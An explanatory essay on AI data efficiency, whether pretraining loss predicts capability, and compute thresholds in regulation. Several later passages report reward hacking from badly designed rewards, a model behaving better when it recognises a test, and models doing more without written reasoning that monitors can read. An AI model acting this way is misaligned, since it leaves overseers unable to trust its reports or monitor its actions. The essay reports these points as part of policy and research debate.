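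The last objection is that Llama 3 learned far more than any child knows, including many languages, programming, law and medicine. Suppose its training text were split evenly among 1,000 fields, each with as much to learn as a child learns from 100 million words. Each field would get 15 billion tokens, still more than 100 times what the child heard. But 1,000 is a guess, and what a model learns about grammar and reasoning from one field also helps it in the others. A better comparison would be to train a model on 100 million words and test it on things children can do.

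### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM has run roughly this test since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the fourth edition. The two English tracks limit training data to 10 million and 100 million words. Counting repeats, a model may see at most 100 million and 1 billion words respectively, which usually means ten passes over the data. Entrants also submit snapshots from fixed points in training so the organisers can draw learning curves.

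The organisers introduced the limit on repeats in 2025, after finding that entries with more compute had done better the year before. They thought repeating the data hundreds of times was unlike how children learn and unfair to poorer laboratories. They chose not to limit compute, partly because counting FLOP is harder than counting words and might discourage people from entering.

The rules let an approved external model write training text for an entry or give it feedback. The words that model writes count towards the entry's limit, but the text it was trained on does not. Llama 3.1 8B was on the approved list in 2025, so an entry trained on 10 million words could benefit from a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Comparing an entry with a child therefore requires checking whether the entry had help from such a model.

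Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report results for 32 models. The organisers' baselines included GPT-2, trained only to predict the next token, and GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which also learns to fill in hidden tokens. The table gives average scores on language tasks.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 49.1 | 55.4 |
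| GPT-BERT baseline (mostly hidden tokens) | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million, so by this measure the newer method needed less than a tenth of the data. Some of that difference may come from weak settings for GPT-2, which the organisers call a naive baseline. The winning entries were different models, so the last row is not a learning curve. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat the best baseline.

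The 2025 contest also tested two of Frank's explanations for children's efficiency: that they learn from several senses and that they learn through conversation. The only entry trained on text and images scored below the baselines. The best entry that learned from a teacher's feedback averaged 37.6 across all tests, against 43.5 for the best text-only baseline. These results don't refute Frank, since few teams took part and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's sensory experience. For 2026, the organisers merged the tracks for both approaches into the text tracks.

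Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, list the leading entries on the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026. This leaderboard is separate from the workshop's awards. Their own model led with a total score of 42.25, and the best model from another team scored 41.80. An AI system called Qiushi Engine carried out the research behind the leading model, from reading the literature to running the experiments. These totals cannot be compared with those from 2025 because the organisers changed the tests and their weighting.

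Scores on individual tests are more informative. The last column below shows a model from *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) that learns how to split words into tokens as it trains.

| Test | Guessing | Ten listed models, 10 million words | One model, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | 50 | 67–73 | 78 |
| Tracking objects as they move | 20 | 17–29 | 22 |
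| Physical common sense | 37.5 | 36–41 | 40 |

Models can clearly learn grammar from the amount of language a child encounters. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. The larger model therefore did not need most of the extra data in the 115,000-fold gap to learn this skill. On the other two tests, the small models scored barely above chance. A preschooler can follow a toy from one box to another, so the gap in learning between children and models seems real here, though children learn this by watching toys and the models had only text.

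### How compute can replace data

A developer with little data and plenty of compute can train a larger model. The essay on the efficiency gap suggests that size also partly explains how the brain learns from little data, since it has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times the parameters of the largest AI models. But under the scaling law with corrected constants, even an infinitely large model would need about a seventh of Chinchilla's tokens to reach the same loss. Patel gets about a tenth using the original constants. Both savings are far smaller than 100,000-fold, though the law describes models trained on their data once and may not hold for other ways of learning.

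Another option is to repeat the data. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. One with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that made one pass over 178 billion. To describe the declining value of repeats, they fitted this formula:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

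U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh data that would be equally useful. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique data, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and 100 passes are worth 16 times, which is the most the formula allows. With 100 million unique tokens, reaching the lowest loss took about 7,000 times as much compute as the usual single-pass recipe.

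More recent work shows that repetition can also do harm. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) directly compared runs on repeated data with runs on fresh data. Suppose a model makes four passes over 1 billion tokens and ends with the same loss as a model trained on 3.4 billion fresh ones. The 3 billion repeated tokens reduced the loss as much as 2.4 billion more fresh tokens would have, so each was worth 0.8 of a fresh token on average.

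In their experiments, a token's second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh token. The average value of repeats fell to half after four or five passes when the model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it had 300 per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same data, an outcome the 2023 formula can't represent.

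The order of the repeats also mattered. Repeating one portion of the data several times before moving to the next gave a much higher loss than making full passes through the dataset, even with identical token counts. A paper that reports only the number of unique tokens and passes therefore leaves out the order of the repeats, which affects the result.

Larger models memorise a small dataset sooner. Chai and Xiong found that, with the data held fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Weight decay discourages memorising by shrinking every parameter slightly at each training step. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay reduced the harm from overfitting by about 70%.

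Kim and colleagues combined several such methods to see how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens of web text if compute were free:

1. They tuned the number of passes and the size of the model. Beyond a certain point, more of either made the loss worse.
2. They increased weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual amount. Larger models then kept improving.
3. They trained several models on the same data, each with a different random start and data order, and averaged their predictions. Researchers call such a group an ensemble.

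| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Estimated data saving | Saving without extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, tuned | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, larger models | 3.43 | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| Ensembles of such models | 3.17 | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

The 5.17-fold saving assumes an infinite number of infinitely large models, so 3.75-fold is the figure to quote. It comes from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each model made 16 passes over the data, as the paper's rule of thumb implies, training all five took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 80 times the compute of training one such model for a single pass.

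Users can run a single model and keep most of the ensemble's improvement. Kim and colleagues had eight models with 300 million parameters each generate text, then trained one new model of that size on the generated text and the original data. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. They also report a 17.5-fold reduction in data when they gave an existing Llama model further training in mathematics. Their ensemble used 4 billion tokens and scored 40.6% on average, while ordinary training on the full 73 billion scored 39.2%. But the ordinary run used another team's settings, and on the smaller dataset a better batch size alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so some of the reduction probably comes from better tuning.

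These savings are useful where text is scarce, as it is for most of the world's languages. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a contest called Slowrun, which now gives entrants 100 million tokens and almost unlimited compute. A few methods save both data and compute. In an experiment cited in the efficiency-gap essay, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens from simple computer-generated patterns. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

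### Two hours of Atari

Game-playing systems can learn more from each example by simulating play. EfficientZero, published in 2021, was an early success on Atari 100k, a test that covers 26 old video games. A system gets 100,000 actions in each game, which *Optimistic World Models* (2026) equates to roughly two hours of play. EfficientZero learns to predict the result of each action, and it searches through simulated sequences of actions before it moves. It also reanalyzes its earlier games using its improved predictions and learns from them again.

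Researchers score each game on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The efficiency-gap essay reports that a 2024 successor, EfficientZero V2, averaged 243% with a median of 129% and beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. It scored 62,000 in Asterix against the human's 8,500, but only 100 in Private Eye against about 70,000. A few very high scores raise the average, so the median and the number of games won are fairer summaries.

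Results from 2026 are also uneven. Two hours of play is evidently enough for an AI system to master some games but far too little for others. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110.4% for a single model that plays all the games, compared with 114.2% for STORM, an earlier system that the researchers retrained. In November, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reported an average of 1,204.5 points in Alien, or 15% on the human scale, where random play gets 184.8 points and the human gets 7,128. The same method reached 16% in Amidar, another maze game.

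The two-hour limit applies only to real play. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) notes that sample-efficient systems use fewer frames but take a long time to train. Byrnes argues that imagined practice should count in comparisons of AI with people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned by playing about 40 million games against itself. If all but 100 of those games had been imagined, he would still want to know about the 40 million. A robotics company whose machines break when they fall would care more about the 100 real ones. A paper can satisfy both by reporting real actions, imagined actions and compute separately.

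### Chollet's argument, and why skill still matters

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that high skill alone does not show intelligence, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, even if the system can do nothing else. By his definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and go through the same experience, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

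In simplified form, a task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

where generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has met before, priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is what it took in while learning. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, one after studying 1,000 games and the other after studying 100 million. They have the same skill, but the first shows far more ability to learn.

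Chollet's formula counts as experience only information that is new to the system and relevant to the task, so a token count can't simply be used in its place. A thousand copies of one page, for example, add no more experience than a single copy. Nobody knows how to measure experience in this sense for 15 trillion tokens. A high score is weaker evidence of an ability to learn when the token count is large, because the training data may have covered the task thoroughly. Whether it did depends on what the data contains and how much it overlaps with the test.

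*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this covers everything people mean by the word. For many purposes, this dispute doesn't matter. Someone who needs a contract checked cares whether the model finds the mistakes, regardless of how many contracts it read in training. Someone assessing whether a model could help an attacker break into a network also has reason to look at the skill itself.

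Low sample efficiency also matters less for software than for people. Patel observes that a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. A developer can train a model that way once and use it in billions of sessions. The efficiency-gap essay concludes that AI could automate many jobs even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people do.

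Chollet's distinction matters most when the task is new. A model trained on millions of known software flaws may be excellent at finding more of them, and its score accurately reflects that danger. But the score is a poor guide to how well the model would handle an unfamiliar system with little documentation. To measure that, an assessor has to give the model a new task and count how many examples it needs.

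### Learning within a prompt

Models can also learn from a prompt, the text a user gives them. If a user tells a model that in an invented language the plural of "dak" is "dakim" and the plural of "sol" is "solim", the model will probably give "tarim" as the plural of "tar". Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters do not change, so it can't apply the rule in a new conversation unless someone supplies it again.

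The model may have needed billions of tokens to become able to learn from two examples, and counting only the examples would leave out that training and make the model look as efficient as a person. In 2025, the BabyLM organisers tried to replace some of their fine-tuning tests with prompts, but models trained on BabyLM's small datasets could not learn reliably from the prompts. The organisers cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A model in the 100-million-word track sees at most about 1.3 billion tokens, even counting repeats.

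A paper should therefore report two learning curves. One shows how the score rises with more training data when the number of examples in the prompt is fixed. The other shows how a finished model's score rises with more examples in the prompt. The second can improve quickly even if the first hardly changes. The efficiency-gap essay gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles Chollet designed so that each requires working out a new rule from a few examples. It argues that recent models need nearly as few examples as people do, after training on far more data than people learn from.

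## What compute and loss do not show about capability

Models trained with more compute have tended to have lower pretraining loss and higher test scores, across many orders of magnitude of compute. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues fitted models whose sizes differed by a factor of more than 200. Another group trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and predicted the loss of two large runs from experiments that used 1/300 of the compute. The group then used loss to predict the models' average error over a set of tasks. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older models equal preparation for MMLU, compute alone explained 95% of the variation in MMLU scores.

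If one model took 10^22 FLOP to train and another from the same year took 10^25, the second is almost certainly more capable. That inference is much weaker if the two figures are within a factor of ten of each other, if the models come from different years or developers, or if the question is about one particular skill. The link between compute and capability is easier to examine in stages, from compute to loss, from loss to general capability, and from general capability to performance on a single test.

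### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models on the company's own code, starting with GPT-3.5. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports several of the values. GPT-4o, from 2024, has a loss of 0.904, which means it typically gave the actual next token a probability of 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761 (a probability of 47%), and an unreleased model from the same month has a loss of 0.732 (48%).

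Most of that fall is recent. For METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, with a bend in February 2026. The second line, which covers only nine months, is 7.1 times as steep as the first. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, which is sensible because the other models entered the chart only when OpenAI released them. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, METR gives a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

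*gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation than OpenAI suddenly getting much better at pretraining. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, close to the bend, the company's president described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once it could scale up again, OpenAI could have enlarged its runs several times in quick succession, because it already had the chips. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

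The flat stretch before the bend looks odder than the fall after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had only a slightly lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If the loss had fallen steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have dropped by about 0.057 a year, and the curve would have had no bend.

Loss fell from 0.876 to 0.761 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The Chinchilla scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much effective compute that drop needed. With the law's corrected exponents, ten times as much compute, used well, removes about a third of the loss above the irreducible minimum. The result depends heavily on that minimum, which OpenAI has not publicly estimated for its code.

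| Assumed minimum loss | Rise in effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 8-fold |
| 0.6 | 21-fold |

The exponents come from a different kind of text, so the table is only an illustration. But even the growth in the middle row is ordinary for a company that had put off enlarging its runs. The loss curve can't show how much of an eightfold rise came from more FLOP and how much from better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's data and asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

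Another source of doubt is that the test text is all code. Putting more code in the training mixture will lower a model's loss on code, whether or not the model gets better at anything else. Researchers who measured small models on 546 kinds of text found that models trained only on Common Crawl were unusually poor at predicting many of them. Loss on a single sample of one company's code can't reveal such gaps.

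OpenAI also concedes that it had little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but has a related concern about how the models split code into tokens. GPT-4o used a larger vocabulary than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Suppose a file is 300 tokens long in the old vocabulary and the loss is 0.90 per token, or 270 in total. If the new vocabulary splits the same file into 280 tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the loss per token rises to 0.96. This could have hidden real progress before 2026 and made the later fall look more sudden than it was.

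A little more disclosure would separate most of these explanations.

| Explanation for the faster fall | What OpenAI could publish to test it |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Pretraining FLOP for each of the 13 models |
| Better methods | The same FLOP figures, and small runs of old and new methods at equal compute |
| More code in the training data | The share of code in each mixture, and losses on other kinds of text |
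| A change in vocabulary | Loss per byte of text |
| Chance, or leaked test material | Error ranges, and a second held-out sample |

The FLOP figures would be the most valuable, and OpenAI must already have them.

### Loss and capability sped up at different times

If loss tracked general capability closely, measures of capability should also have started rising faster in early 2026. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own combined index did.

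Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the Epoch index earlier, to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments by the blogger nostalgebraist that was still growing in late 2026, breaks the index down by company and argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, possibly because large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. On this account, each company's rate of progress jumped once, and neither jump required a jump in pretraining.

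According to Techkoll's summary of their 5 December note, three METR researchers suggested that loss and the indices diverge because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and neither index limits how many a model can produce. A model can therefore improve on benchmarks while its pretraining loss barely changes.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps will finish the task 37% of the time. Better pretraining that cuts the error rate to 0.8% raises this to 45%. If post-training instead teaches the original model to check its work and catch nine in ten mistakes, it will finish 90% of the time, with no change in pretraining loss.

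METR's idea easily explains how capability could rise in 2024 without a fall in loss. It does less well at explaining why the indices stayed on trend in 2026, when loss fell fast. For that to happen, progress in using output tokens would have had to slow at about the time pretraining sped up. It may have slowed, because a company has to divide limited chips and researchers between the two. Alternatively, post-training may not yet have caught up with the new pretrained models. METR presents its idea as a hypothesis in an unfinished research note.

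### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki published the curve to support his proposal that developers use loss, with other measurements, to set common limits. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone.

The argument starts from Pachocki's view that a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, where it learned to predict an enormous amount of text. He thinks the special techniques that AI systems seem to consist of mostly harness that intelligence for particular tasks. On this view, post-training is like teaching a very well-read person to do a job. A model's performance on tasks reflects post-training as well as pretraining, just as the person's work reflects both the job training and what they already knew. Loss is a more direct measure of what the model learned in pretraining.

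Loss also has practical advantages, most of which 机器之心 lists. It is one number that reflects a broad range of abilities. It does not saturate as benchmark scores do, because a model can keep lowering its loss until it reaches the irreducible minimum, and even the best current models seem to be some way above that. Lorica (2026) is sceptical of a single limit in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* but agrees that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

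The best argument for measuring loss may be that a developer can do it before reinforcement learning begins, and therefore before the model has learned to act on its own in pursuit of rewards. A low loss would be a warning that new abilities may soon appear, including some that nobody has written a test for. A benchmark can only measure an ability someone has thought of, and only once the model is fairly good at it.

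Pachocki also has a reason to worry about strong pretrained models in particular. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading the reasoning they write down, but OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without written reasoning. A model with a very low loss could therefore do more without its monitors noticing.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his company's losses. He also compared both companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives some of the results, as reported by 机器之心. Its losses can be compared only within a company.

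| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
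| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, as expected if OpenAI built them on much the same pretrained model. But o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which is about 19 months of frontier progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores differ by more than ten points.

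Ranking models by loss works even worse for GPT-4.5, which predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Some of o3's advantage comes from inference compute because, unlike GPT-4.5, it reasons at length before answering. Loss is still an inadequate measure of the finished system, since users and attackers have access to that reasoning ability.

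In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a rough lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Even the lower bound assumes that the developer does competent post-training, because a freshly pretrained model that only continues text would do badly on many benchmarks, however low its loss.

These pairs are weaker evidence about Pachocki's claim than they seem, because his claim is largely about potential. GPT-4.5 had a better foundation than o3 but had not had the same reinforcement learning, and with it might well have overtaken o3. To test the claim, a developer would give identical post-training to several pretrained models with different losses and compare the results. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 come fairly close to this test, since Anthropic post-trained them at about the same time. Fable 5.2 had the lower loss and scored two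 points higher, which is consistent with Pachocki's claim, but the gap is very small.

The larger differences in the table also support his view. Every model with a loss well below that of its developer's 2024 models scores far higher than they do. Loss seems to track capability fairly well over several years but poorly within a single generation, where the effects of post-training can easily outweigh differences in loss.

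Because loss is an average over tokens, it misses some of what matters for a task. If five tokens in a 1,000-token proof contain the decisive ideas, a better model could raise the probability of those five from 10% to 90% and lower the average loss by only 0.011. Slightly better guesses about spacing and punctuation could lower it by the same amount, but would not help with the proof. In measurements on real text, the most common strings do dominate the average.

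### Kaplan's objections to a limit

Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning. Another is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. It could wait until after the official measurement to reduce the learning rate, a usual step that lowers the loss. It could also train on objectives besides predicting the next token, or format its data differently from the test text. Reinforcement learning could then produce an equally good product.

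If a limit were based on pretraining loss, a developer could make its model's loss look worse without losing customers, because they don't pay for low loss. Making a capability score look worse is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. The developer wouldn't need to intend any deception, since the limit would make a training method that happens to raise the measured loss more attractive than one that doesn't.

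This objection applies much less to a figure in a research paper than to a limit. A researcher who reports loss to show progress has the opposite incentive, which is to make it look low, for example by choosing test text that resembles the training data. Knowing what a developer stood to gain from the number therefore helps readers judge which way it might be wrong.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he gives misbehaviour ratings for four models that went through post-training together, which fall as the pretrained model gets larger and stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for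 Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so its good rating may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding on hidden reasoning but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch.

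The two proposals are closer than they appear in the exchange. Pachocki wanted limits based on loss and other measurements, so examples of what loss alone would miss don't refute his proposal. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies and test models the public can't use. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss, and nobody has yet published the controlled comparison of post-training that would help to settle the question.

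### Why the two companies' losses are not comparable

The losses of 0.761 for OpenAI's best released model and 0.237 for Anthropic's do not show which predicts text better, because each company measured loss on its own text and in its own units. For example, if a token of code averages three characters, a loss of 0.9 per token equals 0.3 per character.

Converting the units would not make the losses comparable, because some text is easier to predict. Percentage reductions aren't comparable either, because the irreducible minimum loss can differ between texts. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, over roughly the same period. If the minimum were 0.5 for OpenAI's text and 0.2 for Anthropic's, OpenAI would have removed 35% of the loss that any model could remove, and Anthropic 53%. With other minimums, the order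 could reverse.

Measuring loss on a shared test text would still favour the company whose training data most resembled that text. OpenAI's models would presumably beat Anthropic's at predicting OpenAI's code. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which found a 12-fold gain from newer datasets, used benchmarks instead of loss for this reason. In a fairer comparison, a third party would measure the loss per byte on many kinds of text that neither company had seen.

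The times at which the two curves bend are easier to compare. Techkoll reports METR's finding that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat, which fits gw's account of a problem specific to OpenAI.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on which models are compared. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. The best released model in November 2026 had a loss of 0.237, so the rate since April was about 0.022 a year, hardly any faster. Using the best internal model that month, at 0.225, gives a rate of 0.043 a year, but this exaggerates the speed because it compares an unreleased model with earlier released ones. This calculation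 would not show a drop just before April, so it can't rule out an acceleration at the start of the year.

The capability scores are also biased, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration available to the public. This difference could account for all of Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra. It does not affect comparisons among OpenAI's models, such as GPT-4.5 against o3.

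### From loss to a single test

Forecasters often want to predict something narrower than general capability, such as whether the next model will pass a particular exam. A falling loss helps surprisingly little with such predictions, even for multiple-choice tests, where scoring looks simple.

A model might be asked "What is the capital of Australia?" with four options, and scored as in the usual ARC test, where its answer is the option it gives the highest probability. Most of the model's probability goes to continuations other than the four options, such as "The" or "It". Here are invented figures for three models of increasing size.

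| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| Sydney | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Auckland | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2% |
| Vienna | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 3.22 | 1.61 |
| Canberra's share among the four options | 50% | 33% | 71% |
| Marked | Right | Wrong | Right |

The loss on the right answer falls steadily as the models get larger. But the medium model has also learned that Sydney often appears in text about Australia, and it learned this faster than the fact it needed. So the small model answers correctly, the medium one doesn't, and the large one does.

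Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark depends on the probability a model gives to a few specific wrong answers as well as to the right one. Researchers studied how this affects the relationship between compute and performance, using five families of models and 12 benchmarks. They started with the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which followed compute closely. They then converted it to a plain probability, divided that by the total probability of the listed options, and finally marked each answer right or wrong. The relationship with compute weakened over these steps, mostly because of the comparison with the wrong options.

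Forecasting accuracy also requires predicting how the probability of the wrong answers changes with compute. The researchers found that it varies somewhat regularly with the probability of the right answer, so such forecasts may be possible. An ordinary loss figure can't provide them, because it records only the probability of the text that actually came next.

Averaging over many questions makes accuracy easier to predict, as long as the models don't all choose the same wrong answers at the same size. Researchers in a later study trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on as many as 350 billion tokens and could extrapolate benchmark accuracy fairly well. Predicting accuracy directly from the training budget worked better than first predicting loss and then using it to predict accuracy, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. But these researchers controlled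 the data and method for every model, while an outsider with one FLOP figure for a commercial model has no such series of smaller runs to extrapolate from.

The same problem arises with abilities that matter more than geography. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. Researchers can infer from a lower loss that a model is likely to be stronger than the last one, but not whether it will be better at chemistry, persuasion or finding software flaws.

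### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On the day Kaplan published Anthropic's losses, his co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. This disclosure may matter more to regulators than the losses do.

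Kaplan says methods have improved so fast that a run's total compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's capability than its pretraining loss. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit its own pace. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

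This figure is rare and useful, but it is incomplete. "Most" allows for exceptions, which could include Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. "Released" excludes internal models, one of which scores seven points higher than Fable 5.2. It is also unclear from the statement how Anthropic counts compute. The total could omit generating synthetic text or training a teacher model, either of which may take more compute than the final run. Anthropic could resolve these questions by reporting one number per model and stating which stages it includes.

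Even on the weakest reading, the statement means that at least some models that led the field at release were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than nine times that amount. If both figures are right, two companies reached similar capability with very different amounts of compute. If the estimate is too high, other outside estimates may also be too high, especially those that assume older and less efficient methods.

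This is also awkward for laws that use compute thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers should be 10^25. The European Union's higher threshold is already 10^25, and some of the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP will be above it. "Far less" could mean that others are below 10^25 too.

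Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws aimed at the scale of pretraining would struggle as developers turned to reasoning at inference time. He also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limit, but OpenAI's losses for 2026 make that look much more like a pause. His warning about the law has held up better, since o3 gained its 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss.

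### Thresholds as a first filter

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models were already beating much larger old ones. Better data, post-training, tools and longer reasoning all raise capability, and a count of training FLOP misses much of their effect. A compute threshold fixed in law would therefore soon apply to the wrong models. She recommended thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

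Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend a more modest use of compute. They agree that it is a crude proxy and should not determine which precautions a developer must take. But a developer knows its planned compute before training starts, measuring it takes little work compared with testing a model, and faking it is fairly hard, so it is suitable for picking out the models that deserve a closer look. The choice of precautions can then depend on tests of the model itself.

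The defence works well against the complaint that some models above the threshold are harmless, because testing such a model and filing the paperwork costs little compared with training it. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because a regulator that relies on the filter will never look at them. Hooker's criticism is strongest here, and Anthropic's statement is the best evidence for it so far.

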